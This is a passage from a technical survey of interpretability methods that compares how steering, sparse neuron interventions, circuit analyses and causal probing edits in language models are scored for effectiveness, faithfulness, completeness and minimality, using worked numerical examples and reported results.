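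A more basic difficulty is that the number of nonzero entries depends on the axes. The vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has four nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 2. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the vector, it becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), with one nonzero entry and an L1 norm of 1, though its length is still 1. The choice of axes in the residual stream is largely arbitrary, since we could rotate them and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. This matters in practice for sparse autoencoders. Strengthening one feature takes a single number, but the vector for that feature usually has nonzero values in almost every entry of the activation, so whether the edit is minimal depends on whether we count features or entries.

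### What to count

Parameters are only one of the things that can be counted to measure minimality. The table compares six possible edits to the residual stream of GPT2-XL on a 19-token prompt. "Entries changed" counts the numbers the researcher changes directly, not the later activations that change as a result.

| Edit | Parameters | Entries changed | Layers | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
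| A steering vector at every point | 1,459,200 | 1,459,200 | 48 | 19 |
| Dynamic scalars at every point | 76,800 | 1,459,200 | 48 | 19 |
| A fixed scalar at every point | 912 | 1,459,200 | 48 | 19 |
| One steering vector, used at every position of one layer | 1,600 | 30,400 | 1 | 19 |
| One scalar, at the last position of one layer | 1 | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| One entry in each layer, at the last position | 48 | 48 | 48 | 1 |

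The 912 scalars have far fewer parameters than a full set of steering vectors, but they change exactly as many activation entries. They also have fewer parameters than the single steering vector in the fourth row, which changes activations in only one layer. Someone worried about overfitting would prefer the scalars, but the single vector would probably seem more minimal to someone who wants to know where to look in the model.

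The number of locations is probably the more useful figure for explanation. Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors five times on the same prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions each time, but their lengths across layers and positions changed much less, and highlighted similar tokens to the activation scalars. We can therefore learn little about the model from the individual entries, and rather more from where the vectors are long.

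The table does not include the size of the edit. A scalar of 0.02 and a scalar of −3 both count as one parameter, though the second reverses the activation and doubles its length. The length of the added vector measures the size of the edit, but it poorly predicts how far the output probabilities move.

### Steering with 64 neurons

Dense steering vectors often have far more nonzero entries than are needed to steer the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), refusal vectors kept most of their effect when 85% to 96% of their entries were set to zero, and some of the important entries were the same across different methods. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of changed units from the start.

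Ernst and colleagues treat each entry of an attention head's output as one unit, which they call a neuron. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention block, and the entries are taken before the model converts the heads' outputs into an addition to the residual stream. Gemma 3 4B has 69,632 of these neurons, Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 and Qwen 3 8B has 147,456, so 64 neurons are less than 0.1% of the total in each model.

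The aim is to make the model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. For the task of naming capitals, the prompt might contain only "Q: Ecuador" and "A:", and the model should answer "Quito". The method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), has four steps:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten worked examples each and on 100 prompts without examples. For each neuron, subtract the second average activation from the first.
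2. Use a gradient to estimate how much adding this difference to the neuron would raise the logit of the correct answer on the prompts without examples.
3. Select the n neurons with the highest estimates.
4. Adjust the strength of each change in up to 50 steps to make the correct answer more probable. Neurons can enter or leave the set, but at most n can have a nonzero strength.

The fourth step sets a hard limit on the L0 count. The count has no useful gradient, so the optimiser follows the gradient of the task and then discards all but the n largest strengths. The search can still get stuck with a poor set, so Ernst and colleagues run it from ten starting points. They acknowledge that this takes more computation than methods without such a search.

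The adjustment is necessary because changes to different neurons affect one another. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number twice and multiplies the copies. With an input of 3, the output is 9. Adding 1 to the input gives 16, a gain of 7, and adding 1 to just one of the copies gives 12, a gain of 3. Doing both gives 5 × 4 = 20, a gain of 11, which is more than the separate gains combined. The estimates in the second step ignore such interactions. When Llama translated English words into French, some of the 16 neurons with the best estimates actually lowered the logit of the correct answer.

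The tests covered six "extractive" tasks, where the answer is in the prompt (such as picking the fruit from a list of three words), and six "abstractive" tasks, where it is not (such as the capitals task). The table gives the average share of correct first tokens on new prompts. The main comparison is with a function vector, which researchers compute by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads and then add to the residual stream at one layer.

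| Intervention | Llama: abstractive | Llama: extractive | Qwen: abstractive | Qwen: extractive | Gemma: abstractive | Gemma: extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Function vector at the best layer | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 | – | – |
| 64 neurons, without step 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 64 neurons, full method | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
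| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, full method | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

(An extra normalisation step in Gemma 3 prevents the direct use of function vectors.)

Accuracy with 64 neurons was within three percentage points of accuracy with thousands, and it often matched the accuracy of the unedited model with ten examples in the prompt. On many tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were enough. The lowest score on any task with 64 neurons was 0.70.

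The comparison with function vectors is less conclusive than the table suggests. DSI adjusts each strength to the task, whereas a function vector is a plain average without such training, so not all of the difference can be attributed to sparsity. However, the 64 neurons still did better than the function vectors without the fourth step, when Ernst and colleagues tuned only one overall strength. They also compared the total size of the changes and found that neither method generally made larger ones.

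Small sets of neurons worked better when the method could spread them over the whole model. Ernst and colleagues repeated the search within a single layer, a third of the way through the model. One layer could be enough with 64 neurons or more, but smaller sets were clearly more accurate when spread over the whole model. Minimizing the number of neurons can therefore conflict with minimizing the number of layers. They tried only this layer, so a better choice might narrow the gap.

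DSI had to change more neurons to steer open-ended text. On AxBench, Ernst and colleagues steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts each, and a language model rated the outputs for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it could change as many neurons as the residual stream has entries (2,304 in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger). Performance stayed about the same with 1,024 neurons and declined with fewer. These edits also applied at every token except the first, while those for the 12 tasks changed only the last position of the prompt.

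A small set of neurons is not necessarily specific to its target concept. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they could steer well with 256 neurons each in the larger model. 81 of the neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, and they suggest that these neurons support the expression of concepts in general. Concepts with similar sets tended to be related in meaning, although one group combined real estate, past-tense verbs and hadron physics.

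These neurons may also not be natural units. One could rotate the axes of an attention head's output and adjust the weights on either side without changing what the model computes. The heads would stay the same, but each "neuron" would be a mixture of the old ones. Repeating the search after a random rotation would show whether the small sets depend on the original axes.

### Fewer heads and directions

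*Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) selects whole attention heads and then restricts the edit inside each one. Its method, LocUS, starts from a list of words related to the target, such as "terrible" and "wonderful" for sentiment, each of which has a direction in the unembedding matrix. LocUS keeps the heads whose outputs it can reconstruct unusually well from a few of these directions. For each head, it removes everything from the steering vector outside the directions chosen for that head.

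In the three smaller models tested, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this left at most 5.1% of the heads and about 16% of the dimensions within each. The edit had 0.4% to 0.8% as many degrees of freedom as ordinary steering, which adds the difference between two average activations at every layer. Tallini and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that their combined length matched that of the ordinary method. They then tuned the strength of each method separately, so the final edits were not exactly equal in size.

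LocUS had a stronger effect than ordinary steering in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The exception was sycophancy in Llama, which neither method reduced. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unsteered model's in all nine cases, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 14% to 91%, compared with 1% to 19% for ordinary steering.

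Part of this comes from seeking a stronger effect, since Tallini and colleagues chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping perplexity below twice its normal value on separate validation data. Their comparison of partial versions of the method helps separate this part from the rest. The table shows the results for making Mistral-7B continue film reviews negatively.

| Version | Share of positive continuations | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
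|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.630 | 0.624 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary steering, every layer | 0.254 | 0.620 | 6.9 |
| Word directions only, every layer | 0.008 | 0.622 | 7.9 |
| Selected heads only | 0.012 | 0.622 | 11.2 |
| Selected heads and word directions (LocUS) | 0.009 | 0.624 | 11.6 |

The last three versions were almost equally effective, but the one that acted at every layer raised perplexity far less than the two that acted on selected heads. This is probably because dividing a fixed total change among fewer places makes each change larger. The pattern did not hold for toxicity in the same model, where LocUS had a lower perplexity than the version that acted at every layer (8.2 versus 10.1) but a slightly weaker effect.

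### Fewer token positions

Most steering methods change the activations at every token the model generates. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) instead steer each token with probability p. They use directions from sparse autoencoders to reduce toxicity or to make text more fearful or sad.

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering emotions took more tokens, with 70% giving over 75% of the full effect. The contrast was sharper in Gemma-2 2B, where lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 shrank the reduction in toxicity only from 0.263 to 0.237 but cut the gain in fear from 0.251 to 0.108. At p = 0.1, almost half the reduction in toxicity remained, but nearly all the gain in fear was gone.

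The choice of tokens to steer can also matter. In another version, a single coin flip decides whether to steer the opening tokens of a response. With an opening of 32 tokens and p = 0.9, this changed 27% of all tokens in Gemma and reduced toxicity by 0.230. Scattering the edits over 29% of the tokens reduced it by 0.193.

Perplexity and repetition both increased with the share of steered tokens, and Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that sparse steering offers a better balance between control and fluency. But their main comparison holds the strength fixed, so steering fewer tokens also means steering less in total. Effectiveness levelled off as they raised the strength, which suggests that weaker steering at every token might also have kept most of the effect with less loss of fluency. They also found that the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so, as with the selected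 heads, an edit made in fewer places may need to be larger at each one.

### Whether sparser edits are more faithful

A dense steering vector captures every difference between the two sets of examples used to compute it, including irrelevant ones. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) therefore predicts that a direction built from a few selected features will disturb unrelated behaviour less.

Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this. The earlier four-token model, for example, has probabilities of 0.60 for "Berlin", 0.20 for "Paris", 0.15 for "The" and 0.05 for "Yes", and we could change the logits directly to make "Paris" three times as probable as "Berlin".

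| Edit | L0 | L1 | "Berlin" | "Paris" | "The" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "Berlin" by 1.10 and raise "Paris" by 1.10 | 2 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Raise "Paris" by 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Both edits flip the answer equally strongly and have the same L1. The second changes only one parameter but cuts the probabilities of "The" and "Yes" by more than half. The first has to change a second parameter to keep those probabilities unchanged.

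Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas provide some evidence for sparsity. They steered models that write paths through small grids with walls, aiming for short paths, long paths or safe paths that keep away from the walls. They trained autoencoders on the queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. They averaged the autoencoder features for each kind of path to get a prototype, then steered by moving the features towards the prototype they wanted.

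They then compared autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on the features with otherwise identical ones trained with L2, which penalises squares. They measured non-target drift, the average change in distance to the prototypes they were not aiming for, relative to the starting distance. Drift was 1.18 to 4.9 times as high with L2 as with L1 across all 18 combinations of model, target and penalty weight. In the most extreme case, it was 0.116 with L2 and 0.024 with L1.

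This supports sparse features more than sparse edits, because the penalty applied to the autoencoder's features during training, not to the number of features that steering changed. Drift is also a distance inside each autoencoder, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean fewer side effects in the text. The generated paths are more direct evidence. Steering through sparse features produced a smaller share of invalid paths than applying the same steering method to the queries themselves, by 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and target. It also reached the target slightly more often, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

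Whether sparse edits look better than dense ones can depend on which dense method is used for comparison. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that sparse edits in one model appeared better than dense edits of the same total size, but worse when the layer and available directions were also matched. A sparse edit in one well-chosen layer may look better than a dense edit spread over the whole model mainly because of the layer, not the number of features.

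## How similar criteria are applied to circuits and to probes

Circuit and probe researchers use some of the same words for different tests. Circuit researchers call a circuit faithful when it gives the model's original answer, but an intervention meant to flip that answer fails if the model still gives it. Circuit researchers use "complete" to describe a list of components, while probe researchers use it to describe an edit.

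### Testing a proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for completing sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Others turn the attention of later heads away from "Tom", and three Name Mover Heads copy the other name, "Anne", to the output. The circuit makes up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position in the smallest GPT-2 model.

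To see what the circuit does by itself, they knocked out every attention head outside it and left the MLP blocks running. They knocked out each head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with the same structure but three different names. This average preserves information about grammar but not about which name occurs twice. Setting the outputs to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average.

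Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. The three criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

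Wang and colleagues explain the role of K with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer alone. Suppose the logit difference is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But if C₁ is removed, the proposed circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still scores 4 because it has C₂. The completeness gap is therefore 4, and the researcher has to add C₂ to the proposed circuit to close it.

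Removing any single component from the combined circuit has no effect, because the other half still works. The minimality test therefore removes C₂ first and then checks whether each component of C₁ matters. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several other definitions of minimality, from a weak one that requires at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit's faithfulness to a strong one that requires the smallest possible faithful circuit. The result is different under these definitions, because the combined circuit fails even the weak one and C₁ alone satisfies the strong one. A search for only the smallest faithful circuit will therefore miss half of what this model uses.

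### How the 26 heads scored

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on every set K, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. A greedy search, which built K one head at a time, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but the sets the search found mixed several classes of heads and were hard to interpret.

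Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. Two heads barely met the threshold, lowering the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after several others had been removed.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger one. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both.

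The two circuits differ mainly in the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the correct name. They added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of the eight behave much like the originals, while the rest are more varied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

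Backup heads can also make the wrong heads look important. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the logit difference fell when they replaced the outputs of a group of heads with those from a different prompt. The Name Mover Heads scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When the researchers repeated the test while holding selections of later heads at their normal values, so that those heads could not compensate, the Name Mover Heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

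### Newer versions of the criteria

Recent papers usually report circuit faithfulness as a ratio. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a performance measure such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with every component knocked out. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good. This version of completeness is Wang and colleagues' test with K set to the whole circuit. It would still show that C₁ is incomplete in the example of the two parallel circuits, since the model works without it. But it does not test smaller sets, which revealed the gaps in the 26-head circuit.

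A faithfulness score above 1 is no better than a score of 1, which means the circuit matches the full model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label, while a set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. A circuit that outperforms the model is probably missing a component that normally works against the right answer, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do in the smallest GPT-2. In the same study, the result also depended heavily on the values that replaced the other heads' outputs.

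Disabling a circuit can also reduce performance on other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore take the fraction of performance lost on the target task when they disable the circuit, and subtract the average fraction lost on other tasks. If disabling a circuit removed 90% of performance on the target task, 20% on a second task and none on a third, the score would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This score is closer to faithfulness for an intervention, because it measures side effects.

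### Faithfulness on other prompts

A circuit's faithfulness score applies to the prompts used to test it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer to another variant as a failure only if the circuit scored worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

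| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the entity-binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one of the boxes. A circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Changing only the position of the relevant fact can therefore make a circuit unfaithful.

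Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can be faithful to two tasks at once without representing a single mechanism. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit barely worked on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixed prompts worked on both tasks. Almost all of its connections also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. It probably combines two mechanisms, but this can't be detected from its faithfulness scores.

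However, differences between circuits do not always reflect different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying part of a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections but generally worked on one another's prompts. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. This is compatible with Rai and colleagues' results, because a failure to transfer is better evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in structure is.

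Bayat Makou and colleagues found another cause of misleadingly high scores. Some evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Reproducing an answer and changing it

The table compares a faithful circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense with a faithful intervention in Stoehr and colleagues' sense.

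| | Faithful circuit | Faithful intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | Everything outside the circuit | Activations at chosen points |
| What should happen to the answer | It stays the same | It changes as intended |
| What the usual measure covers | The logits of two answers | The probabilities of all tokens |
| A trivial way to get a perfect score | Propose the whole model as the circuit | Change nothing |

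Suppose an edit makes the smallest GPT-2 prefer "Tom" to "Anne" by 3.56 logits without disturbing anything else. This would be an excellent intervention. A circuit with the same output would be badly unfaithful, with a gap of 7.12. Conversely, a circuit could keep the original logit difference while moving most of the probability to unrelated words. Wang and colleagues' measure would not detect this, though some later circuit studies use KL divergence over all tokens instead. (Researchers also use "faithful" in a third sense, for written reasoning that reflects how a model actually reached its answer.)

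Minimality rules out proposing the whole model as the circuit, just as effectiveness rules out an intervention that does nothing. Stoehr and colleagues also point out that circuit tests switch components on or off, whereas β allows gradual changes.

Completeness, a criterion for circuits, has no counterpart among the three intervention criteria. A circuit is meant to include everything the model uses for a task, including backup components. An intervention needs only one way to change the answer, so it doesn't have to alter the backups if the answer changes anyway.

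For example, suppose two parallel circuits each add 2 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. A researcher applies an activation scalar of 3 to the output of the first. At β = 1, this multiplies the output by 4, and the logit difference rises to 8 + 2 = 10. At β = −1, it multiplies the output by −2, and the logit difference falls to −4 + 2 = −2. The correct answer has the higher logit in the first run and the wrong answer has the higher logit in the second, so the intervention gets a perfect effectiveness score with one parameter. Because the intervention doesn't change the second circuit, its success can't show that the first circuit produces the whole original logit difference. A penalty on the number of parameters also discourages the researcher from including the second circuit.

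### Complete and selective edits

In causal probing, researchers use a probe to decide how to change a property represented in an activation, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then check whether the model's predictions change. This tests whether the model uses the property, provided the edit changed that property and no others.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a measure for each of these conditions. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. Completeness corresponds roughly to effectiveness and selectivity to faithfulness, but both describe the edited activation rather than the model's output. The framework has no measure of minimality.

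To measure them, Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes that played no part in the edit. With δ for the distance between two probability distributions, the formulas are

Completeness = 1 − δ(probe output after the edit, intended output)

Selectivity = 1 − δ(probe output after the edit, probe output before it) / m

Reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

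The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and m is the largest possible distance from the original output, so selectivity runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but reliability close to zero.

Suppose an edit should change the subject from singular to plural, and the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 afterwards. Completeness is 0.9. If the probe for another noun gave "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 afterwards, δ is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. With these values of completeness and selectivity, reliability is 0.82.

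Some methods try to remove a property instead of reversing it. The probe should then give every value of the property the same probability, and Canby and colleagues rescale the distance from this target so that completeness can still reach 0. If, after the removal, the probe is still 90% certain that the subject is singular, completeness is 0.2.

### Results for BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys … the door", BERT should choose "locks" over "lock" because "boy" is singular. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of the other noun, "keys".

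The validation probes and the probes used for editing each had a separate 40% of the data, and the remaining 20% was the test set. Canby and colleagues selected the validation data so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent, because otherwise a probe for one noun might have learned to rely partly on the other. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

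The table shows the results in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | How it edits the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Takes one gradient step to change a nonlinear probe's verdict | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Takes many smaller steps of the same kind | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
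| AutoAttack | Combines several such attacks | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Repeatedly removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes directions chosen to defeat a linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent these properties less linearly in its earlier layers. A method chosen for its performance in the final layer may therefore be a poor choice for studying middle layers.

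The more reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. At most strengths, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero, so BERT almost always chose the wrong form. The gradient-based methods could reduce accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they also disturbed the other noun. Measuring only the effect on BERT's answer would miss this difference.

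### When a probe misreads an edit

Validation probes are trained on ordinary activations but used to evaluate edited ones. This is a particular problem for methods that remove a property. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence with a plural subject, so the probe has been trained on activations of that kind. But no English sentence has a subject without number, so when a method removes number from an activation, it is unclear what the probe should output.

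Canby and colleagues consider the validation probe's difficulty with unfamiliar activations a likely reason for the low completeness of INLP and RLACE. Their implementation of AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, but AlterRep has a completeness score of 1.00 and INLP has a score of 0.33. The probe's difficulty may explain part of this gap, so INLP's score does not prove that BERT could still use two thirds of the original information.

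Measured completeness could also be too high. Researchers developed FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack to make classifiers give wrong answers. An edit that fools one probe may also fool a second one trained for the same purpose, so completeness could be high even if the model still treated the subject as singular. Training the two probes on separate data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Canby and colleagues found similar patterns with linear and nonlinear validation probes, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the type of probe, but they trained neither kind on edited activations.

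### Editing without a probe

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) introduces HDMI, a method that edits activations without using a probe. HDMI repeatedly changes the activation in the direction that most increases the target answer's logit minus the original answer's. In the final layer, this direction is the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, so HDMI amounts to adding a steering vector there. The paper proves that no other edit of the same length increases the logit difference more. An edit chosen only to raise the target's logit can reduce the logit difference, because it may raise the original answer's logit more.

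They used Canby and colleagues' measures and the same collection of Wikipedia sentences, with these results:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Llama-3-8B: selectivity | Llama-3-8B: reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Pythia-70M: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
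| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

HDMI was the most reliable method in both models. However, Khorasani and colleagues edited only the final layer, where FGSM and PGD had already done worse than AlterRep in BERT, so the gap might be smaller in earlier layers. On one of the other grammatical tasks, HDMI was less reliable than FGSM in Llama, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.96.

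Some of the selectivity scores on these other tasks are suspiciously high. In one set of sentences about reflexive pronouns, all four methods scored exactly 1 in both models. The methods had to preserve the type of preposition near the verb, which may hardly have varied in those sentences. If so, almost any edit would score well.

HDMI also serves the original purpose of causal probing less well. If an edit changes only the subject's number, a change in the verb is evidence that the model uses number to choose it. HDMI pushes directly towards the other verb, so the verb should change whether or not the model uses the subject's number. The only evidence about number then comes from the validation probes, which have the same difficulty with edited activations as before.

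### Testing the model's answers instead

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test for similar qualities without validation probes. They try to find the part of an activation that represents one attribute, such as a city's continent, and replace it with the corresponding part from another prompt. If they replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's in "Paris is in the continent of", the model should answer "Asia". After the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

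The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes correctly, and the Iso score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is their average. The best method learns which directions to replace by training both to change the target attribute and to keep the others the same. In Llama2-7B, it scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompt templates. The same method trained only to change the target attribute scored 56.5% and 57.3%. Sparse autoencoders scored 48.6% and 46.8%, below the 50% that making no edit would score (a Cause score of 0% and an Iso score of 100%).

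Separating attributes was easier in later layers. For a city's country, the Cause score was already fairly high at layer 8, but the Iso score was 0.5 and rose to 0.8 at layer 16. An edit at layer 8 could therefore change the country quite reliably but also alter many other facts about the city.

Some of those changes may be reasonable. Huang and colleagues could not fully separate a city's country from its language, even when they trained for it. If an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan in the model, it makes sense for the model to output Japanese as the city's language, but this counts as an error in the Iso score. Validation probes have the same limitation when one property depends on another. An evaluator therefore has to decide which changes should follow from the intended one before measuring side effects.

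## How the three criteria trade off against one another

Any two of the three criteria are easy to meet if the third doesn't matter. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly faithful and minimal. A large set of fitted steering vectors can be effective and faithful on the prompts used to train it. A single badly chosen scalar can be effective and minimal but ruin the rest of the model's output. Meeting all three is harder because changing the model's answer has to shift some probability, and an edit with few parameters has few ways to limit side effects.

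### Meeting two criteria trivially

An intervention that does nothing meets every criterion except effectiveness, while fitted vectors fail on minimality. A 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL offers roughly 1.5 million vector entries to adjust. With that many, training can probably find a combination that flips the answers on a handful of prompts and barely disturbs the other tokens, even if the edit is unrelated to how the model normally answers such questions.

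Without the faithfulness criterion, a single activation scalar can be enough for an effective intervention. If a scalar α = 2 is applied to the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token position, the formula h(1 + βα) gives 3h at β = 1 and −h at β = −1. In the simplified formula that Stoehr and colleagues give for the logits, the unembedding matrix multiplies this activation directly, so the edit triples every logit at β = 1 and changes the sign of every logit at β = −1. On every prompt that the model originally got right, it therefore still prefers the correct answer at β = 1 and prefers the wrong answer at β = −1, which gives a perfect hinge score of E_0 = 0.

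This example is not from Stoehr and colleagues. The table shows its effect on the four-token model used earlier.

| Token | Original | β = 1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin" | 0.60 | 0.949 | 0.05 |
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| "The" | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.60 |

At β = −1, "Paris" ranks above "Berlin", as the hinge test requires, but the edit has reversed the ranking of the whole vocabulary, moving "Yes" from last place to first. In GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the same reversal would make the most probable token one that the original model gave almost no probability. The faithfulness score does reflect the problem, since the KL divergence is 0.34 nats at β = 1 and 1.38 nats at β = −1.

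The simplified formula leaves out the final normalisation. This step cancels the factor of 3, so the logits stay practically the same at β = 1, but it doesn't remove the minus sign, so the reversal at β = −1 remains. In GPT-2, the normalisation step also adds a fixed vector whose sign doesn't change. The answer therefore flips only if this vector supplies less than half of the original logit difference, and the reversal of the other tokens is only approximate. In Llama models, normalisation adds no fixed vector, so the reversal is exact.

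The scalar fails in both runs on prompts that the model originally got wrong, though if the model gets every prompt wrong, α = −2 works instead. The scalar is therefore a poor solution when the model is right about half the time, but a strong one for the sentences about Anne and Tom, where the smallest GPT-2 is almost always right. Requiring a margin helps a little. After normalisation, the edit can't increase the correct answer's lead at β = 1, so it fails wherever the original lead was smaller than the margin.

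### The least KL needed to flip an answer

Effectiveness and faithfulness, as Stoehr and colleagues measure them, conflict whenever the model starts with a preference, even for the best possible edit. The minimum size of this conflict follows from the definition of KL divergence alone, as shown below. This derivation does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

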